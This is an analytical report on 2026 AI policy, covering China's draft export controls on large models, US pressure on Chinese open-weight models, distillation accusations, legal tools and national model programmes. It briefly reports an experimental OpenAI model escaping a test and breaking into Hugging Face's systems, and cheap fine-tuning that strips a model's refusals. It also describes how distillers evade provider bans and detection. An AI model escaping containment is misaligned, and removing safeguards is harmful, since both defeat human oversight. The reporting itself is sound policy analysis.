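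The ranking test can still apply to a model under the size limit. Its Chinese wording covers a model whose capability "reaches a globally leading level", which a note in the annex defines as the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is under the size limit, but Rong places it in the top ten.

The wording leaves developers with several problems. The note, as Token Runner quotes it, does not specify which evaluation to use, and a model can rank eighth on one and fifteenth on another. Because the test applies at the time of export, a model restricted in October could be unrestricted by spring if enough rivals overtook it. A new model has no public ranking until people can use it, so a company that publishes weights on launch day would have to predict its model's ranking. Launching a hosted service first and publishing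 the weights some days later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would largely avoid that problem.

The ministry said the AI entries are mainly meant to keep tools for attacking government and infrastructure systems away from hostile groups, and to ensure that AI stays under human control. It called the revision routine, because the ministries have updated the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, and denied aiming at any particular country. Yuyuan Tantian presented China's technical thresholds as neutral, in contrast to American policy, which sorts countries into friends and rivals.

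That contrast is only partly fair. The June order on Anthropic applied to citizens of allied countries as much as to anyone else. China promises extra help with exports needed for cooperation among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Beijing initiated, so a country's relations with China will make some difference.

The public could comment until November 15. On October 28, Token Runner found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue on the ministries' pages. The thresholds do not legally restrict exports until the ministries adopt them, but one part of the announcement took effect immediately.

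### The registration duty

Since October 16, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register first in the commerce ministry's online system. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it covers exports already begun but not completed. It applies when a Chinese company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, when it licenses the technology for use abroad, or when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity. The last of these would have covered the sale of Manus to Meta. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

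On the form, companies give the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration gives officials notice of a transfer before it happens, so they can still intervene, but it is not a licence.

Within a week of the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. On October 23 MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered some of its models for open release and overseas licensing. The announcement does not list open publication as triggering registration, so these companies apparently regarded an open licence as a licence for use abroad.

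Their experience shows that registration can be quick, but it gives little idea of how quickly the ministry will issue licences, because nobody has needed one yet. Two Beijing lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed some AI entries after companies raised concerns. The lawyers were still waiting to see whether clearer instructions on the procedure would follow.

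### Five cases under the draft

The table applies the announcement and the ministry's explanation of it to five common situations.

| Case | Registration now | Once the draft takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already public, such as Kimi K3 | No | Outside the controls |
| A new open release above a threshold | Yes, before publication | Licence needed, with near-automatic approval |
| Access to a restricted model through an API, app or website | Not among the listed triggers | Outside the controls on large models |
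| An unpublished restricted model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Yes | Licence needed, with ordinary review |
| A foreign company's existing derivative of a public model | No | Outside the controls |

**Weights already public.** The announcement excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. This may not cover a model like Kimi K3, because its licence sets conditions and a strict definition of open source would exclude it. But Chinese officials and state media use the term for any model with downloadable weights. The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily says in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) that open source in AI mostly means open weights. The draft could still apply if Moonshot gave a foreign partner its unpublished training code for K3, because that would be a new transfer.

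The public-domain exclusion does not cover a model that its developer has not yet published. The ministry instead promises open-source AI releases an automatic licence, a process it describes with a phrase that means roughly "file and export". The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, chip manufacturing overseas, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Under the draft, a Chinese company would still need a permit to openly release a model above a threshold, even if the ministry always granted it, whereas a company in the United States can publish weights without asking anyone.

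The promised automatic licence may not cover every open model, because it makes sense only for restricted technology, and nobody may export prohibited technology. The draft would prohibit AI technology that generates malicious code, and GLM-5.3, which Zhipu published in August, is very good at writing attacks on software. A strict official could apply the prohibition to the next such model, whatever its size, though it may have been meant only for purpose-built attack tools.

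Chinese companies can keep selling foreigners access to restricted models through APIs, apps, websites and online software, and can put lightweight versions on customers' devices. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, confirms the exemption for APIs. The June order, by contrast, required a licence for access through Anthropic's servers. Beijing has good reason to prefer API sales because the weights stay under the developer's control, the customer pays a Chinese company instead of an American host, and the developer can refuse or cut off anyone it chooses.

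Foreign customers would be hurt if open releases became rarer. A European company that now runs a Chinese model on its own machines would have to send its data to the developer to use a newer one. Italy, South Korea and Berlin acted against DeepSeek in 2025 over this practice.

**Installation on a foreign customer's servers.** The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China, and copying an unpublished model onto a customer's machines abroad clearly meets it. If a bank in Singapore wanted ERNIE 5.0 in its own data centre, Baidu would need a licence, and the ministry has not promised to grant one automatically. Baidu could probably get a licence easily to serve the bank from Baidu's own cloud in Singapore, because the ministry's spokesperson described such arrangements as relatively controllable. The bank could also avoid the licensing question by downloading a published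 model instead.

A foreign company that has already built a model on Chinese open weights can keep using it or train it further without taking restricted technology out of China. Anysphere trained Composer 2 in the West on weights that anyone could download, Airbnb did much the same with Qwen, and Singapore's multilingual SEA-LION v4 is also built on Qwen. Under the AI Diffusion rule, the United States claimed authority over some foreign models because of the American technology in the chips that trained them, but the Chinese ministries have made no similar claim over models built on Chinese weights. However, if a company also gets unpublished material or technical help from the developer under a private contract, that continuing supply could need registering.

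The draft is unlikely to interrupt any existing product. It could still affect these companies when they want a better base model, since the next Qwen or Kimi would be a new release. Its effect on users abroad therefore depends almost entirely on how the ministry handles new open releases.

### Whether the draft will end large open releases

Some observers read the summer's events as the start of a retreat from openness. Before the draft appeared, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised companies that depend on Chinese models to keep a backup and stop assuming that every future release would be downloadable. CNAS saw the October draft as a possible turn away from openness. This reading rests on the draft's thresholds, which are aimed at the largest and best models, and on officials' discussion of limits on open models in July. An approval that is automatic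 today can also become slow or conditional later without a change in the law.

Beijing's supporters read the same document as protection for open releases. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts said that companies could still export restricted technology if they followed the procedure. Yuyuan Tantian pointed out that the ministry had described what it would not control in more detail than what it would. The account also argued that open weights help safety, since testing a model costs far less than training one and more researchers can do it when they have the file. Open weights do help with testing, but testers cannot withdraw a dangerous model once it is public.

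Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes Chinese support for open weights as partly a hedge against American chip controls. By banning large open releases, China would give up that hedge and leave foreign developers to rely on American models such as Meta's.

The best evidence so far supports the protective reading. In November, People's Daily reported that Moonshot had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the largest open model in the world. Since K3 already had 2.8 trillion weights, its successor must be well above the two-trillion limit. The newspaper praised the release and listed it among China's achievements, along with an official count of more than ten billion downloads of Chinese open models. A government preparing to stop such releases would be unlikely to advertise them. But Moonshot published the model when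 companies only had to register, so the release is weak evidence of how officials will use a licensing power they do not yet have.

If the final catalogue drops automatic licences for open releases, or limits them to models below a certain capability, the restrictive reading will have been right. If it keeps them, the time between a model's launch and the publication of its weights will be more informative than official statements. Moonshot took 11 days with Kimi K3 in July, and Zhipu planned a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 to work on safety. A wait of a few weeks would therefore be normal, while several months for every large model would suggest that officials were holding them back.

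A developer's decision to keep its best model closed would be harder to interpret, because it could simply want the revenue. A refused licence would be much stronger evidence, as would a company cancelling an announced release without a commercial reason. But the ministry does not have to refuse anyone openly. Companies that expect trouble may publish a weaker model and sell the stronger one through an API, which from abroad would look like an ordinary business decision.

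## July to December 2026: Washington looks for ways to discourage Chinese models

While Chinese officials were planning controls on exporting models, American officials were looking for ways to make American companies use fewer Chinese models. Between July and November 2026, American officials threatened sanctions, accused six Chinese developers of copying American models, and discussed making companies disclose which Chinese models they use. As of late November, a private American company could still lawfully download a Chinese model and build a product on it. The only legally binding restrictions covered government computers and contracts.

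### Kimi K3 and the threats of July

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. Within hours of the launch, K3 led Arena's ranking for building web pages with 1,679 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 1,631, according to *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), which the Russian state outlet Sputnik adapted from a Chinese state media report. This ranking alone does not show that K3 is the better model, but Sharma wrote that independent measures put it within one generation of the best American systems.

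On July 20 Axios reported that the Trump administration was reviving plans to limit the use of Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes four earlier proposals. The Commerce Department had examined putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and had circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had considered public warnings. A draft executive order would have made American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability if someone later compromised the models. Officials who feared harm to innovation had stopped all four, but several of those officials had since left. Those who remained preferred purchasing rules, the threat of listing and publicity about security flaws, an approach that one source called "slower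 and more durable" than a ban.

Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Kratsios also said Moonshot had used a platform designed to avoid detection and gained access to export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Soon afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that distillation amounting to theft of American intellectual property could lead to sanctions or an Entity List designation, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

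Uren (2026) wrote that week in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that new Entity List entries seemed certain. None had followed by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, and Reuters reported on November 18 that officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

American technology companies were divided. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir backed a July 24 letter asking Washington to preserve access to downloadable models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Anthropic did not sign. On July 27, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban but supported controls based on a model's abilities and the risk of misuse.

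### What the agencies accuse six developers of doing

The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set out the government's case on September 8 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' development work.

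In the method the agencies describe, the Chinese developer first gets round the American companies' ban on customers in China. It uses proxy services known as "transfer stations", buys access from resellers whose systems hide the customer's identity, or shares premium subscriptions among its staff. Its software then sends large numbers of prompts, switching to another route when a supplier blocks one. The prompts ask for the model's intermediate reasoning as well as its answers. The developer checks the replies in case the American company is deliberately sending worse ones, and trains its own model on them.

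| Developer | Period | Main charge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok outputs to train V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and "significant" Claude Fable 5 data for K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's programming and customer-service dialogue |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini to improve the reasoning and coding of its M2 model |
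| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4's coding and work as an agent |
| Zhipu | By mid-2026 | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, along with Claude data |

The section on DeepSeek mistakenly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025, more than six months before either American model came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the list as written cannot show how DeepSeek made R1. The section on Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which is a poor example of taking something restricted because OpenAI gives it away as an open-weight model.

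The most detailed public figures on distillation come from the American companies. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) lists 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. According to Lawfare, Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. These reports make it very likely that distillation of American models was widespread, although the companies that published them compete with the accused laboratories and outsiders cannot inspect the accounts.

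### The Chinese replies

China's foreign ministry urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

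The ministry is right that the technique is common. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and Kratsios himself has called legitimate distillation vital to open models. But the agencies' complaint is mostly about false accounts and hidden identities, which the ministry's answer does not address.

Moonshot employee Randy Xia disputed the charge about K3. Xia wrote that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and release a leading model in 15 days, which would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

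Xia's dates are misleading because July 1 is about when Fable returned after the Commerce Department's order. Khawam describes Anthropic switching it off for existing customers on June 12, so Moonshot could have collected its outputs before then. Xia also assumes that Moonshot would have had to do all its training after getting the data, but a developer can spend months on the main training run and add another model's outputs in the last weeks. The timing does rule out Fable as the source of most of K3's abilities, because no one could train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch in that time.

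### How much of China's progress distillation could explain

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party believe that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. The public figures support a narrower conclusion. Moonshot's 3.4 million reported exchanges with Claude would total 17 billion tokens if each contained 5,000, which is a generous assumption for many of them. That is about 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5. Distillation on that scale could not have replaced the main training run, which gives a model most of its knowledge.

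A small amount of the right data can still change a model substantially in the later stages of training. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach six smaller models to reason. Moonshot's reported exchanges numbered more than four times that, and MiniMax's sixteen times. Distillation could therefore explain much of how quickly these companies copied new skills, such as working as an agent, but not how they built the underlying models.

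DeepSeek fits the agencies' view least well, because its models are among China's strongest even though its 150,000 exchanges were few by comparison. Sokhansanj concludes that nobody yet knows whether distillation mainly helps leading models or only smaller ones, and proposes that CAISI find out. Purchased data is another possible source of progress. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

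In an April memorandum, Kratsios described the effect more modestly, saying that distilled copies did not match the full abilities of the originals but let foreign companies sell similar models at lower prices (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). CNAS (2026) argues that even this matters, because Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. In Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, the investor Kevin Xu predicts that ending distillation would cause a temporary setback, which would hurt independent laboratories more than large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have valuable data of their own.

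New protections at Anthropic may help show how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. In October the company began to stop customers from altering conversation histories to extract Claude's reasoning, and to look for accounts that collect answers in bulk. It says that customers could extract 90% to 99% less reasoning text after these changes, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. If Chinese developers depend mainly on distillation, their models should fall further behind in 2027, unless they turn to less protected American suppliers. A slowdown would not be conclusive, because tighter enforcement against smuggled and rented chips could also cause one.

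These defences can also harm honest customers. The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so a wrongly suspected customer may get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic puts its detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that could still affect many people if millions use the service.

### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong legal description, because the distiller never obtains the American model's weights or code. Copyright does not fit, since distillation copies no software and an AI system cannot be an author. Patents do not fit either, because reading a model's answers is not using a patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

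In July, Sokhansanj acknowledged that the trade secret case would be different if distillers had obtained reasoning that the supplier keeps hidden, but saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, the agencies listed extracting reasoning among the developers' tactics. If American companies can prove this in court, they will have a better claim than Sokhansanj expected.

The stronger legal route is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people do not break this law just by using information they are allowed to access for a forbidden purpose, so an ordinary breach of a website's terms generally does not violate it. A developer that opens false accounts after a supplier has cut it off has a weaker defense. Congress could also add new penalties. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American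 AI Model Theft Act, which includes sanctions.

A court ruling on Moonshot's conduct would not automatically affect an American company that had downloaded K3 but had no part in the distillation. To reach that company, Washington needs a tool that applies to the use of the model.

### What each tool does to a file on an American server

Take a company in Ohio that downloaded Kimi K3 in August and runs it on its own computers.

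Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not stop the company in Ohio from using this file or downloading the next version, because the list restricts only what Americans supply to a listed company, and the Ohio company supplies Moonshot with nothing. The Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face although its developer, Zhipu, is on the list. Some press accounts nevertheless describe a listing as blocking American access to the listed company's technology. A listing would mainly make it harder for Moonshot to get American chips, and might deter cautious customers.

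Treasury sanctions are stronger because they can bar Americans from doing business with a company. Their effect on open weights would depend on the licence. Users of a model under the MIT licence have no payments to stop or contract to cancel. But Moonshot, in an attempt to earn money from K3, requires large inference providers to sign a separate agreement to host it, which makes the model easier for Washington to restrict. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, American providers could no longer sign that agreement and would have no licence.

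Commerce has one power that could apply to the model file itself. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", including the technology's installation and use. Commerce used this power in 2024 against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. It banned new sales and then software updates, but did not penalise people who kept using installed copies. A similar rule for Chinese models would ban new downloads but let the Ohio company keep its file, which needs no updates to work. Commerce could write a stricter rule that forbade commercial use, and it would have to decide how to treat derivatives.

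Purchasing bans affect the Ohio company's use of K3 only if it sells to the government. The defence act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, would go further and bar federal agencies from buying software that relies on restricted models. If it passed, the company could keep K3 but could lose its federal customers.

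Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would apply to models from ten Chinese companies, and to models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. It is unclear what "substantially" would cover. Anysphere says that only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into its Kimi base, though the model could not exist in its present form without it. Because the definition includes distillation, it could also cover an American model trained on Qwen's outputs, even if that model contained no Chinese weights.

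A host-liability order would affect inference providers more than the Ohio company. A provider cannot realistically guarantee the security of a model that nobody can fully inspect, so many would stop offering Chinese models. Customers with enough hardware could still run their own copies, so the order would most hurt small companies that rent access. The order's legal basis is also unclear, because a president cannot normally create a new right to sue private companies without Congress.

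Disclosure and provenance rules would not restrict downloads. Disclosure rules would require a company using K3 to say so publicly, while a provenance standard would set a common format for company records of a model's origins. Purchasing bans and supply-chain rules would work badly without such records, because officials could not tell which products the measures covered. The records are only as reliable as the declarations of each developer in the chain. A digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy of a file, but it changes as soon as someone fine-tunes or compresses the model.

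| Tool | Copy already on a private server | New download |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Not affected | Not affected |
| Treasury sanctions | No new contracts or payments to the developer | Hardest for models whose licence requires a contract |
| Commerce's supply-chain power | Could forbid use, depending on the rule | Could forbid |
| Purchasing ban | Affected only in government work | Affected only in government work |
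| Host liability | Not affected on the user's own machines | Fewer American companies would offer the model |
| Disclosure | Company must name the model | Allowed |
| Provenance standard | Company must record the model | Allowed |

### Free speech and "informational materials"

Commerce's supply-chain power and most Treasury sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency. Congress later added an exemption that protects the import and export of "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok.

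Someone who wanted to keep downloading K3 could argue that a published weight file is informational material too, because it is a finished work that anyone can copy, like a recording. The government could answer that weights are closer to software, because their main purpose is to make a computer do something, and that Treasury's rules already exclude some software exports from the exemption. No court has decided whether the exemption covers weights. Sharma thinks an outright ban on downloads may be unlawful, and notes that every limit Congress has enacted so far works through government purchasing.

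Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok. *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) describes the 2024 TikTok act as the first federal statute that could remove a major social media platform from the American market. The act made TikTok's Chinese parent choose between selling the platform and losing the American market, and the result was a joint venture with majority-American ownership. The same choice would make little sense for an open-weight model, since the Ohio company already controls its own copy and Moonshot has nothing to sell. The Supreme Court upheld the act in January 2025 mainly because the app collected Americans' data. A model running on an American server does not send that data to China, so the government would need another reason, such as the risk of insecure code or hidden behaviour, and courts would ask for evidence of it.

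The First Amendment would also apply to a new statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. The paper also argues that restricting open releases would be a prior restraint, a limit on expression before it takes place, which American courts rarely allow. The first conclusion would make such restrictions easier to defend in court and the second would make them harder, and the outcome may depend on who sues. Moonshot, as a foreign company abroad, would have little constitutional protection. An American researcher who had retrained Kimi and wanted to publish the result would have a much better case.

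Opponents of a ban also cite the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. PolisPandit's *Banning What Beats Us* (2026) notes that a federal court ruled that source code was protected speech and the government backed down. A court could easily treat model weights differently, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody can read trillions of weights.

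### November: a disclosure plan and the House report

The plan to make companies name the Chinese models they use on their websites became public on November 18. According to ChinaTechNews, three people described it to Reuters, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee, welcomed it as a step towards managing the risks. The Chinese embassy said politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances". Airbnb said its AI ran "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it hosted the few Chinese ones with American providers.

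The plan would depend on embarrassing companies that use Chinese models, and it is not clear that Airbnb's customers would care. Business customers might, particularly those that sell to the government. The rule could also embarrass Washington. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to let the public search proposed regulations, although the FBI accuses Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

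Two days later the House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the report on their seven-month investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee group their 12 recommendations under five aims, which include finding out where Chinese models are running and imposing costs on illicit extraction. Smalley and Bot Mutiny summarise the main ones:

- **Federal use.** Washington should bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, with a narrow process for waivers.
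- **Critical infrastructure.** It should also keep them out of high-risk functions in sectors such as power and water.
- **Provenance.** There should be a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", an itemised list of the models, data and software in a product.
- **Evaluation.** The government should test Chinese models systematically.

Congress has the clearest authority to ban Chinese models from federal use, and the Pentagon already applies a version of this rule to DeepSeek. A rule for contractors is harder to define. A ban on Chinese models in the software a contractor delivers would be fairly easy to write, but one that also covered its programmers' tools could exclude a company merely because its staff had used Composer 2.

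The infrastructure proposal would extend restrictions to private companies, so it would need new legislation or rules from each sector's regulator. It is narrower than a general ban and fits the evidence better, because a hidden flaw in software that controls a power grid could do far more harm than one in a program that summarises support calls.

Systematic evaluation would help with insecure code and hijacking, but much less with hidden behaviour, which ordinary tests are likely to miss. It would also have to cover altered versions of the models, since criminals could use those instead of the originals. The committees cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

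The table separates rules in force from proposals and press reports. It shows their status in late November 2026 unless it gives another date.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | Law since December 2025 |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek in civilian agencies | In force since July 2026 |
| Zhipu's place on the Entity List | In force |
| Agencies' advisory on distillation | Published September 8; advice only |
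| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Proposed; not law in mid-October |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced October 1; not law in mid-October |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee in April; not law by July |
| Bill to promote American open models and publicise Chinese models' risks | Advancing in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) |
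| House committees' 12 recommendations | Recommendations only |
| Sanctions or new Entity List entries over distillation | Threatened in July; none by November 18 |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion, according to Reuters |
| Liability for American hosts | Reported as under consideration by September |
| Supply-chain rule on Chinese open models | Reported; officials blocked a draft in 2025 |

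### A ban, pressure or the open market

Unnamed administration officials had the furthest-reaching plans, and had tried more than once to create what Axios called de facto bans. They cite dependence on Chinese models, distillation and hacking as reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* reports the objection that downloadable weights make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true for criminals, but much less so for large companies with lawyers and lists of approved software. A ban could therefore reduce dependence among big companies while doing almost nothing to stop attacks like those on South Korean banks.

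The Atlantic Council also asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model on an American company's own server, one improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Only Commerce's supply-chain power could cover all three, but it is the tool most exposed to the "informational materials" objection. The Atlantic Council adds that cybersecurity defenders use Chinese models. After an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

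Treasury, the White House science office and the House committees favour pressure short of a general ban. Zhou expects this to discourage Chinese models beyond the government market, because a company that serves both federal and private customers may not want to maintain two versions of its product. Anysphere's plan to explore phasing out Chinese models fits that prediction. But in October, three months after the first threats, the three most used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch easily, so they may be the last to respond to this pressure.

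Pressure works partly because companies don't know what Washington will do next. A company that replaces Kimi because it expects sanctions pays for the switch even if the sanctions never come. This would hurt start-ups most, as any forced change of model does. Clear purchasing rules with a published list of models would give companies the same incentive without making them guess.

Unlike both of these, Amodei's position would base controls on ability and misuse, so they would cover dangerous models from any country and leave a harmless Chinese translation model alone. Such controls work best before publication, but Washington has no power over when Moonshot publishes. After publication it could restrict American hosts, but a hacker would need only one copy from elsewhere. Tech Policy Press makes a related proposal that fits American powers better. It opposes a ban on open models but wants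 their developers to have the same duties to reduce risk as developers of closed ones. That would work for Meta and Nvidia but leave Chinese developers mostly out of reach.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, is among those who would leave the market alone. In July he accused the leading closed laboratories, which he called "already a duopoly" by revenue, of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The companies behind the July letter made a similar argument about dependence on closed suppliers. Many of them profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out the computers. Their argument is still a good one where no American open model can do the job, because customers of a banned Chinese model would have to buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

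However, the market has not produced good records, because suppliers have little reason to reveal a base model that might drive customers away. A provenance standard would address this without restricting any model, and it would not have to single out Chinese ones. It would serve the committees' aims by letting officials find the models they want to exclude. Companies that oppose a ban would also benefit, because they could show a federal customer that a product contained nothing on the restricted list.

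## August 2025 to December 2026: programmes to build domestic models

The United States and China both tightened access to their best models in 2026, and many other governments decided to fund their own. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, excluding the United States and China, up from one project in January 2023. Most of these projects build data centres, and about a third develop or adapt models.

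### Three ways to get a domestic model

A country can train a model from scratch, which means the developer starts with random weights and chooses the training data. The Korean phone company SK Telecom trained A.X K1 this way. The model has 519 billion weights and uses 33 billion of them for each token. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens for 73 days, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $3.6 million to $5.4 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for a weaker chip.

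The final training run is only part of the cost of building a model. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts all the computing for another Korean model, Motif 3, at about $15 million, including experiments but not staff or data. In return, the developer gets full control of the model. It holds the data and training code, needs no one else's licence, and can repeat any stage to correct a fault. But it still depends on foreign chips and has to pay again for each new generation.

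A cheaper way is to continue training a foreign base model on a large amount of additional text, often in the local language. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with about 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Qwen3-32B uses 32 billion weights for each token, almost the same as A.X K1, so the additional training took roughly a hundredth of the operations used to train A.X K1. Taiwan launched its TAIDE project in 2023 with $7.4 million and built the model by adapting Meta's Llama, CNAS reported.

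A country that builds on a foreign base model can run, alter and keep the result, but it cannot examine or repeat the training that gave the base model most of its knowledge. It also inherits the base model's biases and relies on the foreign developer to publish a better one next year.

Fine-tuning is the cheapest of the three approaches. Perplexity needed only 40,000 prompts to change how DeepSeek's R1 answered political questions. Within days, a ministry with a few chips can train a model to write letters in the official style. The ministry gains little control beyond that task, because almost all of the model's knowledge still comes from abroad. But the job is small enough to repeat on a different base model, so this approach ties the ministry least to any one supplier.

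By June 2026, CNAS had found 21 national models trained from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Another 25 projects disclose that they build on a foreign model, 14 of them on Llama. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but now appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its model. Governments still appear to rely much more on American base models than commercial developers do, but this is probably because the count includes projects that started when Llama was the obvious choice.

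### South Korea's contest and its independence rule

South Korea has the most ambitious programme of this kind. The science ministry launched it in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Fifteen consortia applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by the internet company Naver's cloud business, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the games company NC's AI business and the start-up Upstage. It planned to test their models about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained.

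Kan and colleagues put the total state budget at about $350 million. In the first round the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could share. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, and only Upstage accepted.

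The ministry accepted only models whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining themselves. Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* explains that a fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify, however well it performed. Teams could use open-source tools and published designs, but they had to start from fresh weights. They also needed full control of the model, with no outside licence that could limit it.

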